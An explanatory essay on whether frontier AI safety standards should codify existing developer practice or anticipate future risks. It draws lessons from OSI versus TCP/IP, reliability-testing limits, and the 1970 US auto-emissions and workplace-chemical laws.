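# Frontier AI Safety Standards: Codifying Current Practice or Anticipating Risks

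## What it means to codify practice or to standardize ahead of it

A frontier AI safety standard is a document that sets agreed rules for how developers build, test, secure or release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its writers can codify existing practice by writing down what developers already do, or they can write an anticipatory standard, which covers a technology, practice or threat before it exists in the field. Codifying may turn weak practice into a lasting rule, while anticipating may produce a rule that nobody can meet or check.

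A committee writing a standard for frontier AI could codify current practice or go beyond it. By December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy, which describes how a company will manage severe risks from its own models. These policies usually name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The committee could make whatever the twelve policies share the rule. Most of the twelve companies would comply from the first day, but the committee would also be approving any weaknesses the policies have in common. The committee could also aim higher. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, grades audits by "AI Assurance Levels" and calls for research to make two of them, AAL-3 and AAL-4, technically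 feasible. A standard that required an AAL-4 audit today would be ahead of what auditors know how to do.

### Who writes standards, and what makes them binding

The usual definition of a standard comes from two of the main standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Roberts and Ziosi quote it in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* A standard is a document that a recognized body approves by consensus and that provides "rules, guidelines, or characteristics for activities or their results". The World Trade Organization (WTO) formally recognizes three standards bodies, which are ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. National standards bodies sit below these three, and many industry consortia work alongside them with lighter procedures.

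Committees are only one source of standards. In *Multi-mode standardisation*, Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind sort the literature into three modes. In a committee, interested parties work together to choose one solution before it spreads. In a market, rival solutions spread first and compete, and often one wins, as VHS did against Betamax. A government can impose a solution at any point in the process. Many influential standards, including the shipping container, came from a mixture of these modes.

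A committee's standard is voluntary until someone attaches consequences to it. Legislators can cite it in a statute. Under the EU AI Act, for example, developers that follow standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC will be presumed to comply with the Act. Customers can also insist on a certificate, and in some industries one dominant buyer can change the conduct of all its suppliers this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because the buyers of a general-purpose model are scattered across every sector. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write audit requirements into their own purchasing, especially in health and defense. A WTO agreement also encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, though with broad exceptions.

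All of these routes make the initial choice matter more. A committee can revise a voluntary document when it likes, but once a statute or a few thousand contracts refer to that document, a weak requirement may become entrenched, persisting simply because changing it is so much work.

### Cargill's account of the choice

In *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, Carl Cargill, a long-time participant in computing standards, describes the dilemma of a committee that can write a standard from an installed base or write something "future focused". He divides the life of a standard into five stages, from the first idea to implementation. The choice takes effect at the fourth stage, when the committee starts to write, although he thinks the members should have settled it during the preceding discussion.

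Neither option satisfies him. People who standardize after the fact have to "standardize the technical mistakes of the implementation", because any correction would break the systems of everyone who already uses it. People who standardize ahead of the fact have no existing users to disrupt, but they also have no evidence from users, so they may be wrong about the problem, the technology, or whether anyone wants that technology used for that problem.

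Standardizing existing practice can also happen too late. In about 1993, Sun Microsystems began backing an effort to reverse-engineer the programming interface of Microsoft's 16-bit Windows 3.x and turn it into an open standard. When the standard, ECMA-234, appeared in December 1995, Microsoft was already shipping the 32-bit Windows 95, and hardly anyone cared about the old interface. The classic example of standardizing ahead of practice is OSI, a family of network protocols that governments mandated but that lost to the simpler TCP/IP.

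Cargill's account of how ambiguity gets resolved also matters a good deal for safety. Software specifications are almost always ambiguous somewhere, usually because the writers left something out. When a widely used product already exists, it settles the ambiguity, because a rival product has to work with it or fail. An anticipatory specification has no such product, so Cargill added to his original scheme a reference implementation, which shows how the specification is supposed to work, and a set of test suites. Writers who anticipate practice have to build these, while those who codify it already have something like them, at least in computing.

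Cargill says his paper rests on experience rather than systematic data. He also warns that whether a standard has "failed" depends on who is asked, since a firm may join a committee to slow down a rival and be satisfied when the standard collapses.

### What is known about timing

For a long time, standards were written after the products they covered. Cargill dates anticipatory standardization to the 1980s and attributes it to faster change in computing and telecommunications. Product life cycles had shortened, so a committee that waited for a settled product risked describing one that was about to disappear. Committees began to develop the technology while they drafted the standard, which left it unclear, among other things, who would own the patents. *An Empirical Analysis of Development Processes for Anticipatory Standards* (Mitra, Purao and colleagues, 2005) describes the same change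 as a move from selecting existing components to designing new ones in committee. *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* (2015) reports that compatibility standards set before a product reaches the market can help innovation when many parts have to fit into a larger system.

So early standards are not a mistake in themselves. Beyond that, the evidence is thinner than the confidence of many policy papers would suggest.

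The most pertinent result may come from Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), who compared how formal standards and regulation affect firms' innovation efficiency, roughly what firms get out of their innovation effort. In highly uncertain markets, standards were associated with higher efficiency and regulation with lower. In markets with little uncertainty, the pattern reversed. Frontier AI is a highly uncertain market, so an advocate of early voluntary standards could cite this result against early regulation. But the study didn't measure safety, and a rule that lowers innovation efficiency can still prevent accidents.

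*The Effect of Pre-Existing Standards and Regulations on the Development and Diffusion* examines fifty radically new products from 1850 onward. It found that standards and regulations that already existed at the time of the invention shortened the time from the first marketable product to large-scale production, but not the time from invention to first product. This is mild support for setting rules early, though rules that predate an invention differ from a standard that tries to foresee it. A later version of the work, *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation*, says that the literature often notes the harm of standardizing too early or too late, but that nobody has systematically studied how timing affects innovation.

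In *Success factors for standards during the technology life cycle*, van de Kaa and de Vries (2025) asked three academic experts to weigh what makes a compatibility standard win at each phase of a technology's life. For the phase that begins with the first working prototype, the experts put flexibility far ahead of every other factor, because early experience may force a redesign. The sample is very small, but the finding makes sense because a standard written that early is probably wrong somewhere and should be easy to change.

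Some people sort by topic instead of giving a general answer. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 AI standards experts, would give well-established "trailing-edge" issues to the formal bodies and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to newer, faster institutions that work with those bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) devoted a chapter of its 2024 plan for AI standards to priority topics, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024) quotes the draft's description of some urgent topics as "ready for standardization". Business Roundtable, an association of US chief executives, welcomed the approach, which it described as writing standards where the science can support them and doing the missing science first elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) does some of that sorting by listing current practice and relevant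 standards alongside the open problems for each part of risk management.

A topic that is ready for standardization can stop being ready. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, calls the speed of the technology the principal challenge for AI standards. Capabilities shift every few months and researchers keep finding new ways to attack models, so the best evaluation method in spring may be out of date by autumn. NIST's "Zero Drafts" initiative responds to industry's demand that standards bodies move faster.

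### Compatibility standards and safety standards

Cargill's examples nearly all concern compatibility, so his account may not carry over to safety. Firms adopt a common rail gauge or network protocol with little outside pressure because compatibility makes their own products more valuable. A safety standard mostly protects other people. Roberts and Ziosi class it with standards for externalities, the costs that one party's conduct imposes on another, and note that firms typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure to adopt such a standard. They also observe that AI has so far created little demand for compatibility standards, since one company's model seldom has to work with another's. The debate over frontier AI standards is therefore almost entirely about safety standards.

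An anticipatory safety standard lacks the rough correction that the market gives a network protocol. When a committee guesses wrong about a protocol, products fail to connect or customers buy something else. If it guesses wrong about a safeguard, the models work exactly as before, and the first sign of trouble may be an accident. The argument for codifying existing practice, mistakes included, also applies less well to safety. Cargill's reason for keeping an implementation's mistakes was that users depend on them. In a safety standard, a preserved mistake mostly benefits the firms that made it while outsiders bear the risk, and forcing those firms to change may be the standard's whole purpose.

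Firms under outside pressure also have a motive to comply only on paper, whereas a railway gains nothing by pretending to use the common gauge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing development gives AI companies a strong incentive to comply superficially.

### Process and outcome requirements

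The ISO/IEC definition covers activities "or their results", and safety requirements likewise fall into two types. A process requirement obliges a developer to take certain steps, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. An outcome requirement obliges the developer to deliver a system with a certain property, such as a failure rate below some number.

Codified standards lean toward process because a committee can observe the steps in existing practice and an auditor can check them from records. But this doesn't establish what the steps achieve, a point that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, have pressed for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter engineering practices for more critical systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini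 (2011) considered this reasonable. But good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable system, and they found little hard evidence that the recommended practices even make one more likely. They called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still could not agree on what following it allowed them to claim.

Littlewood and Strigini were harsher about DO-178B, the document that governed software in civil aircraft. They paraphrased its position as being that a very low failure probability is necessary, that nobody can prove it, and that therefore "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called this a caricature. Others concluded that, if nobody can demonstrate such a probability, regulators were right to certify without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the choice between two sets of practices still depends on which gives better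 assurance of few accidents, and that this is a question about probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down.

### Achievable and testable

People who call a proposed requirement "premature" may mean that no developer can meet it yet, or that nobody could tell whether a developer had met it. Littlewood and Strigini made this distinction for critical software, writing that its requirements sometimes exceed what engineers can achieve and more often exceed what they can demonstrate. Some requirements can be both met and checked, some only met, some only checked, and some neither.

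| | A known test settles compliance | No known test settles compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms can meet it today** | An equipment rack must be 19 inches wide. | Staff must give serious thought to safety before each release. |
| **No firm can meet it yet** | New cars must stay under an exhaust limit that no model on sale achieves, though a laboratory can measure it. | An AI model must never help anyone build a weapon, whatever the prompt. |

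The rack example is from Cargill, who says 19 inches is "pretty hard to miss". The exhaust limit is a technology-forcing rule, a binding requirement that no available product meets, set to bring about one that does. The limit may be harsh or unwise, but everyone can see how far the industry is from meeting it.

When a committee codifies what firms already do, the resulting requirements are not necessarily testable. For example, every firm could immediately comply with a rule to think seriously about risk, and a cynical firm could produce the same minutes and sign-off forms as a sincere one.

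A single successful attack proves that a model fails the weapons rule, but testing can never certify that a model meets it. Even a thousand unsuccessful attacks prove very little, because someone may invent a better one next month.

### When a number cannot be tested

Putting a number in a requirement often fixes vagueness. But sometimes the number is so demanding that no feasible test can show it has been met, and a few lines of arithmetic will reveal this.

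Suppose a system runs through n independent trials and never fails. If its true chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance has sunk to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this exact form for medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation for samples above 30. For 100 trials without an event, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation is 3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on the rule. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as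 one in a thousand.

If each trial is an hour of operation and the requirement is fewer than one failure per billion hours, setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives n = 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or ten thousand machines running in parallel about 34 years.

Designers do set requirements this strict. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reports that designers of life-critical systems historically aimed for failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli's example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, is ten times stricter than the requirement above. They calculated that a tester should expect to wait over 1.1 million years for one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and added that budgets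 rarely allow more than ten copies.

Most of the paper argues that the possible ways around this problem fail. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. For a system handling ten inputs a second, the required failure probability is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued to that level, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

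Another route is redundancy, where separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. No one can confirm independence at the level that matters either, because joint failures would be so rare that observing them would take as long as testing the reliability directly. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either settle for a lower requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and that "neither option is very appealing".

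Littlewood and Strigini later softened this view a little, granting that cheap computing now allows very long simulated tests. The doubt is then whether the simulation resembles the real world and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also object to readers who took their earlier work to set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

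Few people would require a failure rate as low as one in a billion from a language model. Showing that a model gives no more than one harmful answer per million requests would take about three million trials without a failure, which is a lot of testing but possible. For AI, the assumptions behind the 3/n rule are a bigger problem than the number of trials. The rule requires trials that resemble actual use and a reliable way to detect failures. Attackers look for inputs that the tests left out, so a bound that holds for ordinary users may not apply to them.

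### Evidence other than testing

A developer who cannot test to the required level can offer other evidence, such as formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that such proofs are tractable only if engineers design the system to suit them from the beginning. Large neural networks are a poor fit because engineers train them rather than design them in detail. The developer can also offer records of good engineering practice, which have the weakness already described, or experience in service. To make use of service experience, Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting a less stringent requirement for the start of a system's operating life and admitting openly that this is a political judgment about acceptable risk.

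A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, and Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations under regulations from 1992. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that frontier AI lacks the standards that support safety cases in those older industries. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining evidence supports stronger claims than any single source, but that for some real systems the result still fell short by several orders of magnitude. If a standard requires a safety case instead of a test result, a reviewer must also judge whether the argument is good enough, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

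### Five questions to ask of a standard

The same five questions apply to a network protocol, a limit on car exhaust or a rule for AI developers.

1. **What did it require?** This includes whether the requirement concerned steps or results, and whether it was binding.
2. **Did anyone already do it?** A requirement that one leading firm meets is a different proposition from one that nobody meets.
3. **Could anyone test compliance?** If so, the test may have existed from the start or come later.
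4. **How did the requirement change?** Someone had the power to revise it, and either used that power in time or did not.
5. **What happened?** Firms may have complied, evaded or ignored the standard, and compliance may or may not have reduced the harm.

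## Network protocols: OSI against TCP/IP

In 1977, committees began designing the protocols of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the rules by which computers would exchange data. By the mid-1980s, most large computer companies and most Western governments supported OSI. About ten years later, it had lost to TCP/IP, the protocols of today's Internet. A small community of US defense contractors had developed TCP/IP by building and testing it.

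### How the committees built OSI

In the 1970s engineers disagreed about how data should travel between computers. IBM and the telephone companies wanted "virtual circuits", which set up a connection before any data moves, as a phone call does. A group of computer scientists preferred datagrams, packets that travel separately without a connection. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts that this group submitted a datagram protocol in 1975 to CCITT, the telephone industry's international standards body, which rejected it as too risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, gave up on international committees and went to develop TCP/IP at ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Others took their ideas to ISO, which formed the OSI committee at Britain's request.

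The committee began with an architecture instead of a product. Its reference model, which ISO published in 1984, divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Other committees were to write the protocols for each layer. *The Battle Between Standards*, by Maathuis and Smit, describes TCP/IP as a by-product of a working system and OSI as a framework that preceded any system.

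OSI's trouble started with a compromise. ISO wanted CCITT's agreement, and the telephone engineers still wanted virtual circuits, so OSI included options for both designs. The committee adopted five protocol classes for the transport layer, which moves data from one end of a network to the other. The simplest class suited the telephone companies, and the most complete did roughly what TCP does. According to History of Computer Communications' *ISO/OSI (Open Systems Interconnection)*, the US delegation voted against the draft in June 1982, objecting that the classes were incompatible with each other and that nobody could implement the draft.

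The options in the OSI protocols then made testing impractical. Maathuis and Smit quote a 1987 trade-press estimate that fully checking one transport-layer protocol would take 100 million test scenarios. ISO created a new type of document, the standardized profile, to narrow the choices. But one participant conceded that ISO might have to publish two profiles, because American and European preferences differed.

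Vendors made matters worse by leaving out functions to save money. Some versions of OSI's file-transfer protocol could not update certain files remotely, although the standard provided for this. As a result, two products sold as OSI might not work together properly. Cargill writes in *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* that the first deployments lacked reference implementations and test suites, which caused severe connection problems. Vendors therefore had no working example to copy, and buyers had no good way to find faults before buying.

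### A mandate ahead of its tests

Governments had committed to OSI by then. The National Research Council (1985) recommended that the Defense Department move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI. In August 1988 the Commerce Department issued the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), a set of OSI protocols that federal agencies had to specify when buying network products, starting on 15 August 1990.

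GOSIP was partly an attempt to create a market. One objective of the second version of NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)*, published in April 1991, was to "stimulate the development of commercial products" compatible with OSI. The first version had been mandatory for nearly eight months by then, but NIST could still write only that products "are or soon will be available from major vendors".

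The tests were also late. In March 1991, NIST was still setting up the assessment of test tools, the accreditation of laboratories and the registers of approved products (Nightingale, 1991, *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration*). No existing tool could test all seven layers together. Nightingale also distinguishes conformance tests, which compare a product with the text of the standard, from interoperability tests, which connect it to another product to see whether they work together. A product could pass the first kind and fail the second, for instance because two vendors had chosen different options.

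GOSIP was less strict than it sounds, because agency heads could waive it and agencies could buy other protocols alongside it "for the indefinite future". Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, notes that the government convened a panel to reconsider OSI because TCP/IP use kept growing after OSI became official. The panel concluded in May 1994 that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs (NIST, *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, 1994). A year later, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify GOSIP. European governments had abandoned their OSI-only policies in 1994.

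The figures on actual use are patchy, but they all suggest that OSI adoption was limited. Maathuis and Smit cite a survey of multinational companies' networks in which OSI products accounted for 2% of traffic in 1989 and an estimated 4% in 1991, compared with 15% and 18% for TCP/IP. The number of countries using OSI reached 31 in January 1993 and then stagnated.

### Running code

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's standards, took pride in working differently. In 1992 David Clark, one of its leading engineers, summed up its creed as "rough consensus and running code". *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) traces the history of the phrase. The IETF later wrote the idea into its procedures, under which an Internet Standard should have "multiple, independent, and interoperable implementations" and substantial operational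 experience.

Independence is the important part of this rule. If two teams work separately from the same document and their programs can connect, the document is probably clear and complete enough for a third team to use. If they can't, either someone misread the document or it is incomplete, and the engineers can fix the problem before thousands of customers depend on the protocol.

The rule applies later in the process than the slogan suggests. According to Linuxtopia's *When the Unix community merged with the culture of Internet*, working code was highly desirable but not always compulsory for a Proposed Standard, the entry rank. Promotion to Draft Standard, the next rank, required two complete and independent implementations. In the meantime, the IETF could revise or withdraw a proposal, and it advised against using one wherever disruption would be dangerous. According to Huston's *Running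 Code* (2021), one IETF working group was still debating in 2021 whether to require two implementations before sending a document forward for publication. IETF engineers can and do write specifications ahead of practice, but a specification doesn't get the highest status until people have built and used it.

### Was timing the cause?

Some participants think this story gives too much credit to procedure. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a message to an Internet history mailing list, calls Russell's account accurate but says it dwells too much on the standards process. The average user wanted to reach other people and didn't care whether OSI's five transport classes overlapped. More people were on TCP/IP at any given date, and each new user made it more attractive to the next.

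Public money helped build that lead. ARPA paid researchers to put TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including a version of Unix that many universities used. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. From 1985 the US National Science Foundation required TCP/IP at any university whose Internet connection it funded. The TCP/IP software was also free, while ISO charged for paper copies of the OSI standards.

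But OSI had public money too, and probably more governments behind it. Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, writes that almost every government outside the United States opposed the Internet in favor of OSI, and that the contest wasted billions of dollars. Subsidy alone seems unlikely to explain TCP/IP's success, since both sides had it. The American money, however, went to software that people could already run.

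Russell offers another explanation, that OSI's rules let every interested party take part. IBM's delegates skillfully steered the discussion to suit IBM's business, and the computer and telephone experts never reconciled their plans. TCP/IP's designers avoided this problem because they worked within a community that ARPA controlled. On this view, a later start would not have saved OSI, since the same companies would still have disagreed.

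Maathuis and Smit tried to separate the effect of TCP/IP's head start from its quality. They collected expert reviews that the trade press published while buyers were still choosing, and found that the reviewers favored TCP/IP in many respects, including price, simplicity and availability. OSI had the better file-transfer protocol, and its designers had given more attention to security. Maathuis and Smit concluded that the case gives no evidence of an inferior technology winning through its early lead. As they partly concede, their method has a weakness, because reviewers who praised TCP/IP for being available were counting its head start as quality. But they do have a good example of a network switching protocols despite its installed base. The Dutch university network had used X.25, a telephone-industry protocol that OSI later absorbed, and moved to the Internet's protocol in 1992.

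TCP/IP's head start probably explains much of the outcome. Slow committees don't account for all of that lead, since Cerf and Robert Kahn published their design in 1974, three years before ISO's committee existed. The head start weakens the simple lesson that OSI lost because its designers wrote the standards too early. But it doesn't explain why OSI products had trouble connecting to each other, which would have been a serious fault even without a rival.

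TCP/IP also fits poorly with the view that standards should follow established practice. According to the National Research Council, the Defense Department mandated it in 1978, after only four years of development. CCITT had rejected datagrams in 1975 because they were untested. That is the same reasoning used to argue for codifying current practice, and it was applied against the approach that eventually won. The history of OSI is better evidence against mandating a design that nobody has built and tested than against writing one early.

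### A second anticipatory standard

In the late 1980s, the formal standards bodies wrote other standards besides OSI ahead of the technology, hoping to guide the market toward good products before a poor one became the standard by default. Byrne and Golder (2002), in *The diffusion of anticipatory standards with particular reference to the ISO/IEC information*…, examined how one of these, the Information Resource Dictionary System (IRDS) framework, spread. IRDS was a standard for repositories, which are central catalogues that describe an organization's data and software. Byrne and Golder compared it with the OSI reference model because both were frameworks that preceded the technology and came from traditional standards bodies at about the same time.

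The findings come from Byrne's (2001) doctoral thesis, which Golder supervised. *A longitudinal study of the diffusion of the ISO/IEC information resource dictionary*… followed the standard for eleven years as a single case study. Byrne concluded that new developments had overtaken it, including object-oriented technology and middleware, software that passes data between other programs. Middleware made exchanging data between systems the dominant approach, replacing the central repository in that role. Byrne blamed the slow pace of consensus and the lack of an installed base.

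A single case cannot show how much each of these causes contributed, and comparing IRDS with OSI doesn't help much, because OSI struggled too. Few anticipatory standards have an installed base when they appear, so lacking one can't by itself distinguish the failures from the successes. The finding about middleware is more useful. OSI lost to a better-placed solution to the same problem, whereas IRDS suffered because middleware reduced the industry's need for repositories. A safety standard that assumes one way of building AI models could likewise become irrelevant if developers start building them differently.

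ISO's catalogue still lists ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Information Resource Dictionary System (IRDS) framework* (1990) as a confirmed international standard more than 35 years after publication, so a standard's continued listing is poor evidence that anybody uses it.

### The opposite failure

ECMA-234 standardized a Windows interface that Microsoft was already replacing. Unlike OSI and IRDS, it had a working product and users. Writing the standard only required describing what Microsoft had already built, but it still took about two years. According to *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, the standard also had trouble getting into ISO because ECMA had never satisfactorily resolved the intellectual property claims against it.

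Microsoft could replace the interface whenever it liked and had no reason to wait for a committee of its competitors. A committee that codifies the testing methods of a few AI developers takes a similar risk, since those developers may change their methods before the document appears.

### What carries over to safety

A faulty protocol shows up when products fail to connect, but a company can follow a weak safety rule for years without an accident, and nobody will know whether the rule, good luck or the limited abilities of its models prevented one. An auditor can run something like Nightingale's conformance test on an AI company by checking whether it took the steps in the standard. Nightingale's other kind of test, plugging in a second product and seeing whether it works, has no equally easy counterpart, though hiring outsiders to attack the safeguards comes closest.

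GOSIP did limited harm because agencies could also buy TCP/IP, and NIST could see from their purchases that the policy was failing. Even with this evidence, NIST took almost five years to drop GOSIP. A safety regulator can hardly let companies ignore any requirement they find inconvenient, so a mistaken requirement stays in force until someone revises it. The regulator will also usually have less evidence that a requirement is failing, which is a reason to set a review date in advance.

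The running-code rule carries over in part to safety standards. Before making a requirement binding, a standards body could ask two developers to implement it separately and two auditors to judge the results. If the developers understood the text differently, or the auditors disagreed about who had complied, the text would need more work. Such a trial might have exposed many of OSI's faults before governments mandated it. A successful trial would show that companies can follow a safety requirement and that auditors can check it, but not that the requirement prevents accidents.

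## Two US laws of 1970: car emissions and workplace chemicals

In December 1970, the US Congress passed two safety laws that took opposite approaches. The Clean Air Act Amendments required carmakers to cut three exhaust pollutants by about 90% by the mid-1970s, a standard no car on sale could meet. The Occupational Safety and Health Act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and let it turn existing limits on workplace chemicals into law without a public hearing. Carmakers met the new limits five to twenty years late. Most of the workplace limits that OSHA adopted in 1971 are still in force.

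### From feasible limits to impossible ones

Before 1970, American regulators had tried waiting for emission-control technology to exist before requiring it. When a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require emission controls on new cars in the 1950s, the county's lawyers advised that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market (National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). Federal law from 1965 also tied emission limits to what was already feasible.

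This gave carmakers little reason to develop better controls, because a device could not become compulsory until it existed. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) quotes a cabinet secretary who testified in 1967 that the state of the art "tended to meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

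Congress then reversed the order by requiring cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 rules allowed. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted this into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. For nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns very hot, the target was 0.4 grams per mile by 1976. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, said that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

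"Impossible" was an exaggeration, at least for two of the three pollutants. Engineers already had experimental catalytic converters, which pass exhaust over a metal such as platinum so that the pollutants react and become less harmful. The National Research Council calls a standard technology-forcing only if someone has already shown on a small scale that the technology can work.

### The test behind the number

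Compliance with the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits could be measured from the start because EPA prescribed the test when it issued the limits in June 1971. In the test, a technician runs the car on rollers through a fixed driving pattern while equipment samples the exhaust.

An emissions limit in grams per mile is hard to interpret without knowing the test procedure. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the government changed the test for the 1972 model year and again for 1975. The limits for 1972 to 1974 were stricter than the earlier ones, even though the numbers were higher, because the new test was harder to pass.

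A car also had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. EPA and the carmakers could not wait for every model to cover that distance, so they measured emissions at 4,000 miles, when the engine had settled down, and multiplied by a deterioration factor:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The factor comes from endurance tests on similar cars. If the factor is 2, a car that emits 0.2 grams at 4,000 miles should emit 0.4 grams at 50,000 miles and just pass.

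### The carmakers' challenge

Congress had included what one senator called an "escape hatch". A carmaker could ask for a one-year suspension of the 1975 limits if, among other conditions, it had tried in good faith to meet them and the necessary technology was not available. Five companies applied in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, refused them all in May.

Only one of the 500 test vehicles in EPA's data had met both limits, and no car with a complete control system had been driven 50,000 miles. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for an independent opinion, found that the technology was not yet available, although it thought the larger companies might still succeed under certain conditions. Ruckelshaus therefore relied on a prediction, which the carmakers challenged in court.

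EPA's forecast depended heavily on the deterioration factor, which measures how a car's emissions change between 4,000 and 50,000 miles. For hydrocarbons from Ford cars, EPA used an average of 0.80, which implies that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the Academy had used 2.5. A car could emit 0.51 grams at 4,000 miles and still pass at 50,000 under EPA's factor, but only 0.16 grams under the Academy's. EPA based its forecast for the whole industry on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. General Motors had done little testing of the most promising type of converter, so EPA took the untreated exhaust of a GM engine and applied converter results that came mainly from Fords.

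In February 1973, the D.C. Circuit rejected General Motors' argument that "available" technology had to exist already when a company applied, reasoning that engineers could keep improving their designs until production began. EPA could rely on predictions, but it had to show that its method was reliable, and the judges had "grave doubts" that it was. They sent the decision back and gave Ruckelshaus 60 days to reconsider.

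The opinion also considered the consequences of a wrong decision. An EPA official, George Allen, had argued for strictness because a limit that proved impossible to meet could be relaxed later, whereas a suspension that proved unnecessary could not be undone. The judges thought this overlooked Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford equipped its factories to meet the limit and EPA then relaxed it to rescue a slower rival, Ford would suffer for having taken the law most seriously, because it would be selling more expensive cars that drove worse.

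A one-year delay, on the other hand, would do little environmental harm. The Academy estimated that the 1974 rules already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. If the 1975 models were unpleasant to drive, people might also keep their older, dirtier cars longer.

International Harvester, a truck maker, separately complained that its light trucks could not meet the limits and still haul heavy loads. EPA had answered that other companies could satisfy the country's basic demand for new vehicles. The court instead ruled that Congress had meant the limits for passenger cars, so light trucks fell under different rules.

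Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but wrote that he did not know enough about deterioration factors to judge EPA's method. He would have required the agency to let opponents question its assumptions before it decided. Even with an exact test for finished cars, predicting what engineers could build in two years still required judgment.

### Extensions and converters

In April 1973, Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand*. He set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide for most of the country, and stricter ones for California. The national limits were slightly tighter than the 1.6 and 19 grams Ford had proposed.

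Congress postponed the final limits in 1974, and EPA suspended them again in 1975. In June 1975, the White House (1975) proposed changing the schedule, partly to save fuel and partly because of newly recognized health risks from the converters themselves. Congress set a new timetable in 1977. EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) gives the emissions of a typical new car before controls, a baseline for the reductions the industry had to make.

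| Pollutant | Before controls (grams per mile) | Limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year in which the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | Nearly 13 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models through 1982 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 to 1996, in stages |

Converters arrived much sooner than the final limits. According to the National Research Council, no new car sold in the United States had one in the 1974 model year, while about 81% had an oxidizing converter in 1975. Some cars could meet the interim limits without one, but earlier methods of cleaning exhaust had adjusted the engine in ways that hurt fuel economy and how cars drove. A converter treats the exhaust after it leaves the engine, which may be part of why carmakers fitted so many.

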